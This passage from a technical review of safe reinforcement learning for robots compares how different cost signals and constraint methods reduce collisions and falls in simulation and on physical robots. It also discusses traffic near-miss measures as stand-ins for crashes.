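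The approach cost, which adds up moves towards obstacles, worked for PPO-Lagrangian but ruined CPO's reward, probably because no policy that does the task can bring this cost to zero. CPO then prioritizes lowering the cost, whereas PPO-Lagrangian keeps the reward in its objective and weights the cost by a multiplier that is still finite when training ends. The cost in the last row is stricter because it also penalizes standing still, so only steps away from the nearest obstacle incur no penalty.

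### A cost found by search

He and colleagues therefore automated the design. Their search looks for a small neural network that turns the range finder's readings for obstacles into an extra cost, which the learner adds to the recorded one. The network has only 41 adjustable numbers. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 50 random candidate networks.
2. For each candidate, train one learner with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian on the Goal task with hazards and the point robot.
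3. Rank the candidates by the recorded cost of the two converged policies, leaving out the extra cost.
4. Keep the best 10%. If more than 10% reach zero violations, keep those with the highest reward.
5. Produce the next 50 candidates by adding random noise to the survivors' numbers or rescaling them, and repeat.

No candidate in the first generation eliminated violations, but more and more did in later generations. He and colleagues picked the violation-free candidate with the highest reward.

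They then tested it, with a limit of zero, on the original task and three others it had not been trained for, with five runs each. With the extra cost, both algorithms converged to zero violations on all four tasks, but neither did without it. Reward was lower with the extra cost. The tasks with pillars are the best evidence here about a learner with a binary record, because the search used the graded hazard cost.

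Both algorithms again reached zero violations with the car, but only PPO-Lagrangian did with the doggo. CPO earned hardly any reward with the doggo whether or not the extra cost was used, so its failure was probably due more to the algorithm than to the cost.

A map of the extra cost shows high values in a ring around each hazard, much like a safety margin. The network uses a sigmoid to keep its output from going negative, but a sigmoid is always above zero, so no policy can bring the combined cost down to the limit. The effect is much like that of a negative limit, except that PPO-Lagrangian's growing multiplier now acts on a signal that is present even in batches without violations.

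If the learned cost is in effect a margin, a designer might set one by hand. In tests of several margin sizes by He and colleagues, a margin three times the original eliminated violations with both algorithms but earned much less reward than the learned cost. The comparison gives the search an advantage, because it had hundreds of training runs to find a cost that combined zero violations with high reward. A designer who tuned a margin's width and shape as thoroughly might close part of the gap.

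When He and colleagues trained with the learned cost alone, there were far fewer violations than with the recorded cost alone, but some remained. They suggest this is because the search had only tested the two costs together.

### A safety index built from distance and speed

Ma and colleagues designed their cost by hand but included the robot's speed. Their method, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), uses a safety index

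$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance and $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance grows, which is negative on approach. The designer chooses $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. A positive index means danger. With $\sigma=0$, $n=2$, $k=0.2$ and $d_{\min}=0.2$ metres, a robot half a metre from a pillar has an index of −0.01 if it approaches at 1 m/s and 0.19 if it approaches at 2 m/s. At 0.3 metres, the index reaches zero at only 0.25 m/s.

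The constraint applies to each step separately:

$$\phi(s')<\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\ 0\}.$$

If the index is well above zero, the next step has to lower it by more than $\eta$, and if it is below zero, the next step only has to keep it there. The cost critic's prediction is easy to learn because it covers only how far a single step will overshoot this bound, not a sum over future steps. Every step provides a training example, including steps on which nothing goes wrong. A robot that has learned to avoid pillars still passes them at a distance, and those passes continue to train the critic to predict danger.

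A single Lagrange multiplier would set the same weight on cost everywhere. Since SSAC's constraint has to hold in every state, Ma and colleagues train a second network that outputs a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The policy favours actions with a high value of

$$Q_r(s,a)-\lambda(s)\,Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predictions of the reward critic and the cost critic. On open floor the multiplier can stay near zero, so caution near a pillar doesn't make the robot timid everywhere else.

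In four Safety Gym tasks with the point robot, SSAC had no violations after convergence, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods continued to have violations at a low rate. SSAC earned less reward, partly because some of the other methods drove the robot straight across the hazards.

In the second test, a car turned left in a simulated copy of a real intersection. SSAC still had a cost rate of about 0.5% after training. Ma and colleagues found that, in the cases that incurred a cost, other vehicles had driven into the car after it had stopped, which they regard as a flaw in the traffic simulator. They also ran the trained policy on a real vehicle's control computer, connected to simulated traffic. When they added noise of up to 0.2 metres and 0.2 m/s to the positions and speeds of the other vehicles, the index still met its constraint.

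These results depend on good measurements. The car received the position, speed and heading of each surrounding vehicle directly from the simulator, and it needs the distance and closing speed before and after every step. Ma and colleagues also assume that some action satisfies the constraint in every starting state, which the designer has to ensure by choosing suitable values of $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$.

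Yu and colleagues tested a safety index on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circular path while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the ground. With the index as its constraint, the quadrotor flew above the upper limit and then moved horizontally. They attribute this failure to choosing the index's parameters by rule of thumb, which can cause it to classify the wrong region as safe.

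### Learning the worst future margin

Reachability methods replace the hand-made formula with a learned forecast. They are named after Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines which states still allow a system to avoid danger. The designer supplies only a margin function, such as the required clearance minus the actual clearance, $h(s)=m-z$, and the learner estimates the largest value that $h$ will take from now on.

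In the earlier braking example, two robots are half a metre from a wall, one driving at 1 m/s and the other at 2 m/s. With a margin of 0.2 metres, $h$ is currently −0.3 for both. The worst future value of $h$ is −0.05 for the slower robot, which can stop in time, and 0.2 for the faster one, which can't. The learner doesn't need to be given the stopping distance, but it needs to experience enough close approaches to learn it.

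Yu and colleagues train their critic towards the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max\{h(s),\ Q_h(s',a')\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes learning converge, but it also limits how far ahead the critic can detect a collision. Suppose a robot drives along a wall at a clearance of half a metre and then turns into it. If $k$ steps remain before the collision, the value is about $-0.3+0.5\,\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this is negative when the collision is more than 50 steps away, so the critic rates the robot as safe until then. This is harmless if the robot can still turn away at that point, but not on a long slippery ramp, where it can't.

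On the quadrotor task, the reachability method converged to a policy without violations that followed the circle closely inside the permitted band. A method with a hand-made barrier function also had no violations, but its quadrotor only moved back and forth horizontally. A Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty earned more reward but broke the height limits. In three Safety Gym tasks with the point, car and doggo robots, which had to estimate distance from their range finders, the reachability method again had the lowest violation rate.

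In these comparisons, the Lagrangian learner received a binary cost and a constraint on its sum, while the reachability learner received the margin itself and a constraint on its worst value. Because both the signal and the constraint changed, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps some of the advantages of summing costs. It points out that a sum reflects both the size and the frequency of violations, whereas the worst value is the same whether a robot scrapes one pillar or ten. It uses reachability to identify the states from which the robot can stay safe, and constrains the sum of costs from those states to be zero.

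*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses a smooth version of the maximum, called log-mean-exp, together with a clearance cost that levels off when the vehicle is deep inside an obstacle. For costs $c_1,\dots,c_N$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}e^{\kappa c_t}\Big).$$

In the earlier doorway example, the graded costs added up to 5 for a careful passage and 2.5 for a head-on collision. With $\kappa=10$, log-mean-exp gives 0.25 for the passage and 0.87 for the collision, correctly ranking the collision as worse.

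### Emergency braking and swerving on a slippery road

The June 2026 study *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* tests whether looking ahead adds anything to a good distance measure. A simulated car must steer around a stationary obstacle on a road with little grip and return to the lane. The margin function combines the clearance between rectangles representing the car and the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to skidding.

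The researchers estimated the worst future margin from recorded driving, without letting the learner experiment. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a real car. The researchers mirrored and shifted the recorded paths to produce about 4.4 million samples. Around 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision, but because some paths were shifted copies, these collisions did not necessarily happen on the test track.

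They then trained three versions of the learner in simulation, over ten random seeds. Two used the learned forecast as the cost but adjusted the Lagrange multiplier by different rules. The third used only the current margin.

| Cost | Multiplier rule | Collision-free | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst future margin | Steadier (PID) | 100% | 100% |
| Current margin | Steadier (PID) | 100% | 70% |
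| Worst future margin | Standard | 100% | 90% |

The forecast made no difference to collisions in the trained policies. It did help the car recover after avoiding the obstacle, which matters because skidding off the road is also an accident. But with only ten seeds, each counted as one run, chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven out of ten versus ten out of ten about one time in five, and ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26%. All three versions also included a fixed collision penalty in the reward, so the study doesn't show what any of the costs would have achieved alone.

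### Binary and graded signals on the same task

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) provides a more direct test. It fine-tunes vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A reachability critic predicts the worst future margin in each situation. The update considers only the task reward where the critic predicts safety and only safety where it predicts danger, a rule Tayal and Nambi call a gate.

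The same system was trained with each of two signals. One was binary, with a margin of +1 on safe steps and −5 at a collision. The other was a graded margin based on a separate vision-language model, which rated each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. A simple calibration converted these ratings into the margin. It was fitted to one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. The table shows the trained policies' results, counting a run as a success only if the robot completed the task without a violation.

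| Simulated task | Success, binary → graded | Cost per run, binary → graded |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, navigation | 31% → 54% | 2.80 → 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 65% → 68% | 1.60 → 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 60% → 49% | 7.14 → 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 25% → 45% | 1.20 → 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that the binary signal made task performance collapse on three of the four tasks. The table supports this for two tasks. The difference in household navigation is no larger than the variation between training runs, and in fetching the binary signal did better.

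The graded signal also didn't make the robots safer overall. In the first and last tasks, it more than doubled the cost per run. Successful runs have no cost, so the wheeled robot's cost averaged about 15 per unsuccessful run with the graded signal and 4 with the binary one. The binary signal seems to have produced a cautious robot that often failed to arrive but incurred less cost on the way.

Tayal and Nambi attribute the timidity to the lack of information away from the point of collision, which makes the gate close too early. The choice of −5 may also have contributed. With a discount of 0.99, a critic trained on +1 and −5 predicts a negative value for any state up to 178 steps before a collision. With +1 and −1, this would fall to 68 steps. A binary signal therefore requires a choice of scale, and this experiment used only one.

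How the learner used the signal mattered as much as the signal itself. When Tayal and Nambi kept the graded signal and the critic but replaced the gate with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the wheeled robot's success rate fell to 33%, close to the binary version's 31%.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* trains a robot arm to move among pillars and gives the learner its safety signals through the reward. In preliminary runs where a collision terminated the episode, a learner without the distance-based term ended up colliding in 100% of runs. The researchers then let the arm pass through pillars at a penalty, because they wanted to compare two learners that could both do the task.

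The reward formula suggests how the collapse could happen. At each step the learner loses its distance to the goal plus 0.05 for time, and the default penalty for a collision is 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar values, crashing immediately would have ended the episode, and the losses, for a small penalty. The collapse would then come from the interaction between the penalty and episode termination, which a distance-based term can hide, and would be weak evidence that binary signals can't teach avoidance.

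### A margin on the limit instead of in space

A designer can also be cautious about the budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, point out that a Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the policy has exceeded the limit. They subtract a barrier term from the learner's objective that grows as the expected cost $J_c$ approaches the limit $d$. With $g=J_c-d$ and a strength $\tau$ that the designer chooses, it is

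$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\frac1\tau\ln(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\\[4pt] \tau g-\frac1\tau\ln\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac1\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The slope of this function acts as the multiplier. It equals $1/(\tau(d-J_c))$ while there is room under the limit, and it never exceeds $\tau$.

In the toy example, let the limit be 0.05 collisions per run and $\tau=20$. A policy with 0.01 collisions per run has a multiplier of 1.25, and one with 0.04 has a multiplier of 5. At 0.0475 the multiplier reaches 20, which makes the gap and the detour equally attractive, so the robot settles there. It earns 8.95 instead of 9 and collides 0.0475 times per run instead of 0.05. A spatial margin that closed the gap would reduce the reward to 8 and the collisions to zero.

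The method helps with budget overruns but does little about individual collisions. The multiplier has no effect on a batch without collisions. With a limit of zero, $g$ can never be negative, so the slope is always $\tau$ and the method becomes a fixed penalty.

Four simulated walking robots had to move fast while keeping the cost of speeding under a limit. Yang and colleagues set the limits at half the cost of an unconstrained learner, which put them far from zero, at 250 to 465 per episode. Over six runs, the final policies incurred 94% to 97% of the allowed cost and earned more reward than a Lagrangian method, which exceeded the limit on three of the four robots.

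An older method with a logarithmic barrier also exceeded the limit on three, so the barrier alone doesn't explain the result. Yang and colleagues add a bonus near the limit that encourages the learner to explore actions that strongly affect cost.

### Violations before convergence

In most of these experiments, "zero violations" refers to the finished policy. Yu and colleagues say their method focuses on safety after convergence and causes more violations early in training because it explores up to the boundary of the safe region. Ma and colleagues report a few violations in the first stage of training and can't guarantee that there will be none.

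The experiments also show that SSAC's cost rate over the whole of training converges to zero. Longer training can lower this rate without reducing the total number of violations. A learner that has 2,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards has a rate of 0.0002 after ten million steps. A learner that keeps colliding once every 10,000 steps has had 1,000 violations by then. The first learner has the better final policy but has done twice as much damage, which could decide which method to use on a real robot.

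He and colleagues' search for a learned cost greatly widens the gap between training and final performance. Each generation involves 100 complete training runs, and in the first generation every candidate still had violations after convergence. The result can be free of violations only because all of these happened in a simulator. He and colleagues note that anyone with a new environment can run the search again, but they could not do so on a physical robot. The finding that a finished cost can transfer from one simulated robot to another, as it did with the car, is more useful in practice.

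Tayal and Nambi's graded signal also depends on past harm, because calibrating it requires runs labeled unsafe as well as runs labeled safe. They list the need for enough experience near the boundary of danger as a limitation, and expect it to be hard to meet where unsafe events are very rare.

One way to reduce violations during training is to correct dangerous actions before the robot takes them. The difficulty is that the policy then never feels the consequences of its own bad choices. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) deals with this by charging an "imaginary cost" for each action that the filter blocks. If $a$ is the policy's action and $a^*$ the replacement, the cost is

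$$\Delta\phi=\phi\big(f(s,a)\big)-\phi\big(f(s,a^*)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $\phi$ is a safety index. If the blocked action would have raised the index to 0.19 and the replacement leaves it at −0.01, the policy pays 0.2 without having come near a pillar.

The filter guarantees training without violations if the designer has chosen the index correctly and can compute $f$. The second condition is hard to meet. Ma and colleagues compared SSAC with the same kind of filter in Safety Gym, where they could return the simulator to an earlier state and test several actions from it. They had to leave the filter out of the driving experiment because the traffic simulator, like a real car, doesn't allow this.

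*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) replaces the exact calculation with a learned one. It trains a fallback policy and a reachability critic without a model of the robot, then uses the critic to determine at each step whether the fallback must take over. In Safety Gymnasium, this made violations significantly less frequent while the main policy was learning, though without a formal guarantee. Because the filter has to learn which situations are dangerous, a full count of violations would also include those during its own training.

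## Trials on physical robots: violations counted and signals recorded

A simulator can be reset in a moment after a crash, but somebody may have to pick up a physical robot, and a bad crash can end the experiment. A sensor or a person also has to detect each collision or fall. Some researchers have accepted thousands of crashes on a cheap robot, while others have tried to keep crashes gentle or rare.

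### Crashing on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a small drone into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor settings during about 40 hours of flight. They crashed it on purpose because human pilots don't crash into avoidable obstacles, so recorded human flights contain no examples of what to avoid.

The drone was a hobby model with a protective hull. It took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered an impact, then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so even a crash the drone could not recover from cost almost nothing. In a second round, a partly trained network flew the drone, so the new crashes came from situations where the network still made mistakes.

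An impact is a binary signal, so to get an earlier warning, the researchers labelled the first camera images of each flight as safe for flying straight and the last ones as unsafe, and ignored those in between. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart. In flight, it classified the left part, the right part and the whole of the current image, and the drone turned towards the clearer side. This is image classification with no reward or cost limit, but it shows how much a robot can learn from collisions when they do little damage.

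After 11,500 crashes, the drone flew in six test settings, two of which it had seen in training. Its average distance in each setting before it crashed or started circling ranged from 22 to 115 metres. The range was 3 to 26 metres with a method that estimates distances from the same camera, and 69 to 120 metres for human pilots who saw only the camera image. In a corridor with glass doors, the drone averaged 28 metres, compared with 3 for the distance-based method, probably because a depth estimate treats glass as open space. Each average comes from only five flights, and in one building the flights lasted an average of 47 seconds.

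### Slowing down where the prediction is uncertain

Most robots can't take thousands of full-speed impacts. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, accept that a robot has to collide in order to learn, but try to make the early collisions slow. Their robot predicts the probability of a collision from its camera image and a planned sequence of moves, and picks the plan with the lowest cost

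$$C_{\text{task}}+\tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2,\qquad \tilde P=L\big(\bar f+\lambda_{\text{std}}\,\sigma_f\big),\qquad L(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, and $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the plan falls short of the task, such as driving at a target speed. Several neural networks each output a number $f$, with average $\bar f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The function $L$ turns such a number into a probability. The designer fixes the weights $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$.

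Suppose a small car has a target speed of 1.2 m/s. Its task cost is the shortfall from that speed, and the weights are $\lambda_{\text{coll}}=5$ and $\lambda_{\text{std}}=1$. The networks' average output is $\bar f=-3$ in two places, which corresponds to a collision probability of about 5%.

- In a familiar place the networks nearly agree, with $\sigma_f=0.2$. The cautious probability $\tilde P$ is then about 6%, and the cheapest speed is the full 1.2 m/s.
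- In an unfamiliar place they disagree, with $\sigma_f=3$. The cautious probability rises to 50%, and the cheapest speed is 0.2 m/s.

If the car hits something in the unfamiliar place, the impact has 1/36 of the energy it would have at full speed. Without the uncertainty term, the car would drive at 1.2 m/s in both places.

The disagreement comes from training each network on a different random resample of the data and from switching off random units during prediction. Where the robot has a lot of experience, the networks are trained on similar data and their outputs are similar. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before converting the outputs to probabilities, because the conversion can hide it. If the outputs range from −11 to −5, every probability is below 1%, and the disagreement almost disappears.

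Trials of the method used a one-tenth-scale car with contact switches on its front. The switches record only that a collision happened, and the factor $v^2$ adds a measure of its severity. A training run had 200 drives of at most five seconds, about 15 minutes in all, and a person carried the car back to a starting point after each one. A drive ended at its first collision, so a run could include at most 200 collisions.

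The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the uncertainty term than without it. This is weak evidence because each version had only two runs. If 100 of the 400 drives without the term had ended in a fast crash, a 13% reduction would be 13 crashes, which is about one standard error of the difference. After training, both versions finished nearly 70% of their drives without a collision.

A second experiment used a quadrotor, with five runs of 100 flights for each version. To protect the quadrotor, a pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and the learner counted each takeover as a collision. The recorded violations therefore depended on one person's judgement of when a crash was imminent. The uncertainty term led to substantially fewer recorded violations, especially at high speed, but the quadrotor took longer to approach its target speed. In one run it flew slowly without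 colliding, then flew faster and collided, and then passed the obstacle at high speed. Growing confidence can therefore lead the learner to fly faster and collide later in training.

Kahn and colleagues tested in simulation whether the term helps simply by making the robot slower everywhere, by replacing the disagreement with a constant. Small constants made training no safer, and a large one made it safer but badly hurt performance. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ didn't make training safer. The benefit therefore seems to come from slowing the robot where the networks disagree, and the method fails if they agree on a wrong prediction.

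### Falls of four-legged robots

Driving slowly makes a collision mild, but a walking robot can fall at any speed. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk from scratch in about 400 episodes, or two hours. A person had to reset it whenever it fell or drifted too far. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also trained a Minitaur and warns that falls quickly damage the hardware. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports hundreds of human interventions per training run in that work.

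Ha and colleagues set out to remove them. Their Minitaur learned forward and backward walking at the same time, so that one skill could bring it back when the other had carried it to the edge of the training area. After a fall, a hand-written routine took more than 12 seconds to stand it up, longer than a whole episode. A Lagrangian learner had to keep the robot's tilt within 15 degrees of level from front to back and 30 degrees from side to side. The safety signal, taken from an inertial sensor, was the number of degrees left before those limits, so it was graded, unlike a record of falls.

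On flat ground, two of three runs needed no human help and the other needed two resets, both because the robot was stuck in a corner. On a soft mattress and on a doormat with crevices, training took 5.5 and 4.5 hours and needed 20 to 30 resets, mostly because the training area was smaller. The reset counts don't measure how often the robot fell, because it could stand up by itself. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation.

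*Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) applies caution in unfamiliar situations to a Unitree Go1, a larger four-legged robot. A penalty at first keeps its joint movements small, because small movements around a standing pose rarely cause a fall. The permitted range grows during training, but shrinks by a tenth when the robot's movement differs greatly from a learned model's prediction. The robot learned to walk at up to 0.62 m/s in about 80 minutes, or 80,000 steps. Without the penalty, it moved too violently for the researchers to collect even a small amount of data.

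A fall means a tilt of more than 30 degrees, and each one takes up 5 to 10 seconds. In simulation, Smith and colleagues also tried training a critic to predict falls and penalising the actions it rated as dangerous. The critic needed tens of thousands of steps to become accurate, so it could not prevent the early falls. The real robot trained for only 80,000 steps in total. They counted its falls when they tested finished policies on a ramp, grass and a mattress, but their comparison of falls during training comes from simulation.

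In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) count falls while training a real 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1 robot. Their binary cost is 1 when the robot's body is less than 10 centimetres above the ground and 0 otherwise. A recovery controller takes over when the robot's height, tilt or sideways motion leaves a chosen range. The robot didn't fall in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or in 29 minutes of learning a "catwalk" gait, with its feet placed close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. The paper gives a total of 115 minutes, although these times add up to 102.

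The low count depended on a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers had an approximate model of the robot's motion and a recovery controller tuned in simulation. They also adjusted the range that triggers the controller by running random behaviour on the real robot, but they don't report how many times the robot fell during that stage. For two-legged balance, the robot started from a policy trained in simulation.

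### Humanoids and the damage per fall

Humanoids fall more easily, and a fall can do more harm. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. After most of them, the robot was working again within 3 to 5 seconds. Only two falls (about 5%) caused hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, but with so few falls the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18%.

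A support can also catch a robot when it falls, as in *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A robot arm holds a 56-centimetre, 3.4-kilogram humanoid by four elastic ropes while the humanoid learns to walk on a treadmill. The system records a failure when the torso pitches too far or a force sensor on the arm measures a strong horizontal pull. The arm then lifts the humanoid so it can start again. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the walking speed of a policy pretrained in simulation.

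The arm's support also affects what the humanoid learns. When the arm stayed high throughout, the humanoid came to rely on it, and its performance collapsed once the researchers lowered the arm. When the arm was low from the start, the humanoid fell often and learned more slowly because the data were poor. Lowering the arm gradually by two centimetres worked best. Hu and colleagues compare stability by body tilt and the force on the arm, not by the number of falls.

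Other researchers train robots to fall with less damage. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a legged robot to land softly and in a chosen pose, and tests this on hardware. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six main causes of falls from hardware experiments, such as sensor drift and slipping feet, and reproduces them in a simulator. It uses the resulting 81,920 simulated trajectories to train one network to predict falls and another to limit the damage. The hardware experiments therefore only need to identify the causes of falls, because the simulator generates the training data. This training reduces the damage per fall but not necessarily the number of falls.

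### Force, power and cameras instead of a contact switch

A robot that assembles parts has to touch them, so a contact switch would record a violation at every successful insertion. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) therefore uses measured force on a real UR3e arm that plugs in an industrial connector. The arm may command a large force while it moves freely, but the limit shrinks as soon as its sensor detects contact. Large forces risk damage, cut episodes short and bias the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) also uses force readings to detect hazards, and reports an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation and on a real robot.

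The jumping bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) has to land on its wheels, so touching the ground can't count as a failure. Its training episodes end when a wheel lands too fast, when a joint reaches its limit, or when total mechanical power, a stand-in for electric current, gets too high. The limits start wide and tighten as the robot improves, because strict limits from the start could stall learning. Each limit still gives a yes-or-no signal, triggered at a level of severity the designer chose.

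A camera could in principle detect collisions on robots without contact or force sensors. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how well three models that interpret images and text could tell whether a robot was clear of obstacles, in contact or about to collide. The best model scored 56% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A human expert scored 74% on the same clips, so a person labelling video would also make many errors. The models found it harder to recognise contact between the robot and its surroundings than danger to a person. A learner that relied on such a model to detect violations would miss some and be penalised for others that never happened.

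Much of the work on learning safe behaviour for robots controlled by vision-language-action models is done without physical robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, explains that researchers have mostly evaluated reinforcement learning for these models in simulation, because it needs many samples and real exploration can be dangerous. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves the policy entirely inside a learned video model of the world.

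Simulated violation rates suggest why. In *CarryOn* (2026), a model trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations still had a violation in 52.6% of simulated episodes. At that rate, a real arm would have a violation in about half of its attempts. With the original model, a runtime filter reduced the rate from 71.1% to 22.7%, but the share of episodes that succeeded without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%.

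### Hardware counts beside simulated ones

Two of the studies of four-legged robots report both kinds of result for the same method.

| Task | On the robot | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues: walking on flat ground | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets in three runs of about 1.5 hours; falls not counted | About 40 falls |
| Yang and colleagues: catwalk gait | No falls in 29 minutes | About 335 falls in 13,600 episodes |
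| Yang and colleagues: balancing on two legs | Fewer than 5 falls in 28 minutes | About 980 falls in 13,600 episodes |

These results do not show that real robots are safer, because the simulated learner had far more episodes in which to fall. The simulated robot was also a different model, almost twice as heavy, and used a learned recovery controller, which worked less well on the real robot than the tuned controller did.

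The hardware trials are also too short to establish a low fall rate. By the rule of three, 29 minutes without a fall rule out only rates above about one fall in ten minutes. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) found no violation of a hard constraint in 5,000 simulated evaluation episodes, which rules out rates above about 6 in 10,000. Few hardware experiments could run that many episodes, although simulated results can't reveal errors in the simulator itself.

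Comparing two methods on hardware is harder still. If one method halves another's fall rate, an experiment that gives each equal time needs roughly 46 falls under the worse method and 23 under the better one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Yang and colleagues recorded fewer than five falls, all with their own method. They left the other methods out of the hardware trials because these couldn't collect even ten episodes without falling. The comparison that would show the benefit most clearly would therefore have caused too many falls to be practical.

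Small trials can show that a procedure works at all. Three runs with two manual resets are good evidence that a Minitaur can train for an hour and a half almost unattended, since the earlier approach needed hundreds of interventions. A single serious fall would also disprove a claim that the recovery controller always works, and Yang and colleagues report that theirs sometimes fails.

The number of violations also depends on what is counted. In a simulated test of a robot arm, *Alpha* (2026) recorded 124 safety alarms from only two incidents. The incidents lasted 602 steps in total, so a binary cost summed over steps would be 602. Similarly, the accumulated cost that Wendl and colleagues report for their race car isn't a count of collisions.

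Violations in earlier data are also easy to leave out of the count. *Bresa* (2025) trains a robot in a simulated maze that involves frequent contact. Its three best runs averaged 148 violations in 500 episodes, compared with 261 for a competing method. Bresa's training also used 50,000 recorded steps that contained 6,034 violations, and a physical robot would have had to collect those steps first.

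## Road traffic records as a test of near misses

A near-miss cost helps a learner only if fewer near misses also mean fewer collisions. Robot trials produce too few collisions to test this, but road traffic provides a much larger record. Crashes on a local road can be so rare that it takes years to judge whether the road is safe, which is why traffic researchers have counted near misses for decades.

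### Time to collision and other conflict measures

Traffic researchers call a near miss between road users a conflict. In 1972, John Hayward proposed a scale of danger for near misses. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which presents a method for finding conflicts in long traffic videos, still cites his paper. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who counted conflicts by eye, according to *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026).

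Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a car that closes on something ahead, it is

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{z}{v},$$

where $z$ is the gap and $v$ the closing speed. A car 20 metres from a stationary lorry at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the designer of the toy robot sets the margin in the speed-aware cost to zero, that cost is 1 exactly when the time to collision is at most $k$.

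Time to collision takes speed into account, but it misses some dangers. A car following another at 5 metres and the same speed has no finite time to collision, although it will probably hit the car ahead if that car brakes hard. For crossing paths, researchers use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Other researchers count evasive actions such as hard braking, which depend on how the driver responded as well as on the danger.

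### Crashes and near-crashes in instrumented cars

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and let them drive as usual. The largest such study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), followed about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how algorithms searched 5.5 million trip files for events such as braking at 0.65 g or more, and how reviewers then checked the video.

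A crash was any contact or unplanned departure from the road. A near-crash involved no contact but required someone to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. The search found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or 1.7 near-crashes per crash. Of the crashes, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, and only 271 were probably serious enough to report to the police. There were 10 near-crashes for each of these police-reportable crashes.

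The ratio also depends on how hard the researchers looked. Reviewers started with the strongest signals, and Hankey and colleagues expect that they missed many more near-crashes than crashes. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020), a study of school zones, used a later version of the data with 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes, or 3.7 near-crashes per crash. An earlier study of 100 cars found 11 per crash. A designer who used one of these ratios to convert a collision limit into a near-miss limit could set it wrong by a factor of six.

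### How well near-crashes predict crashes

The 100-car study covered about a year of driving around Washington, D.C., and recorded 69 crashes on video and 761 near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used its data to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. They required that the two have similar causes and that their frequencies rise and fall together.

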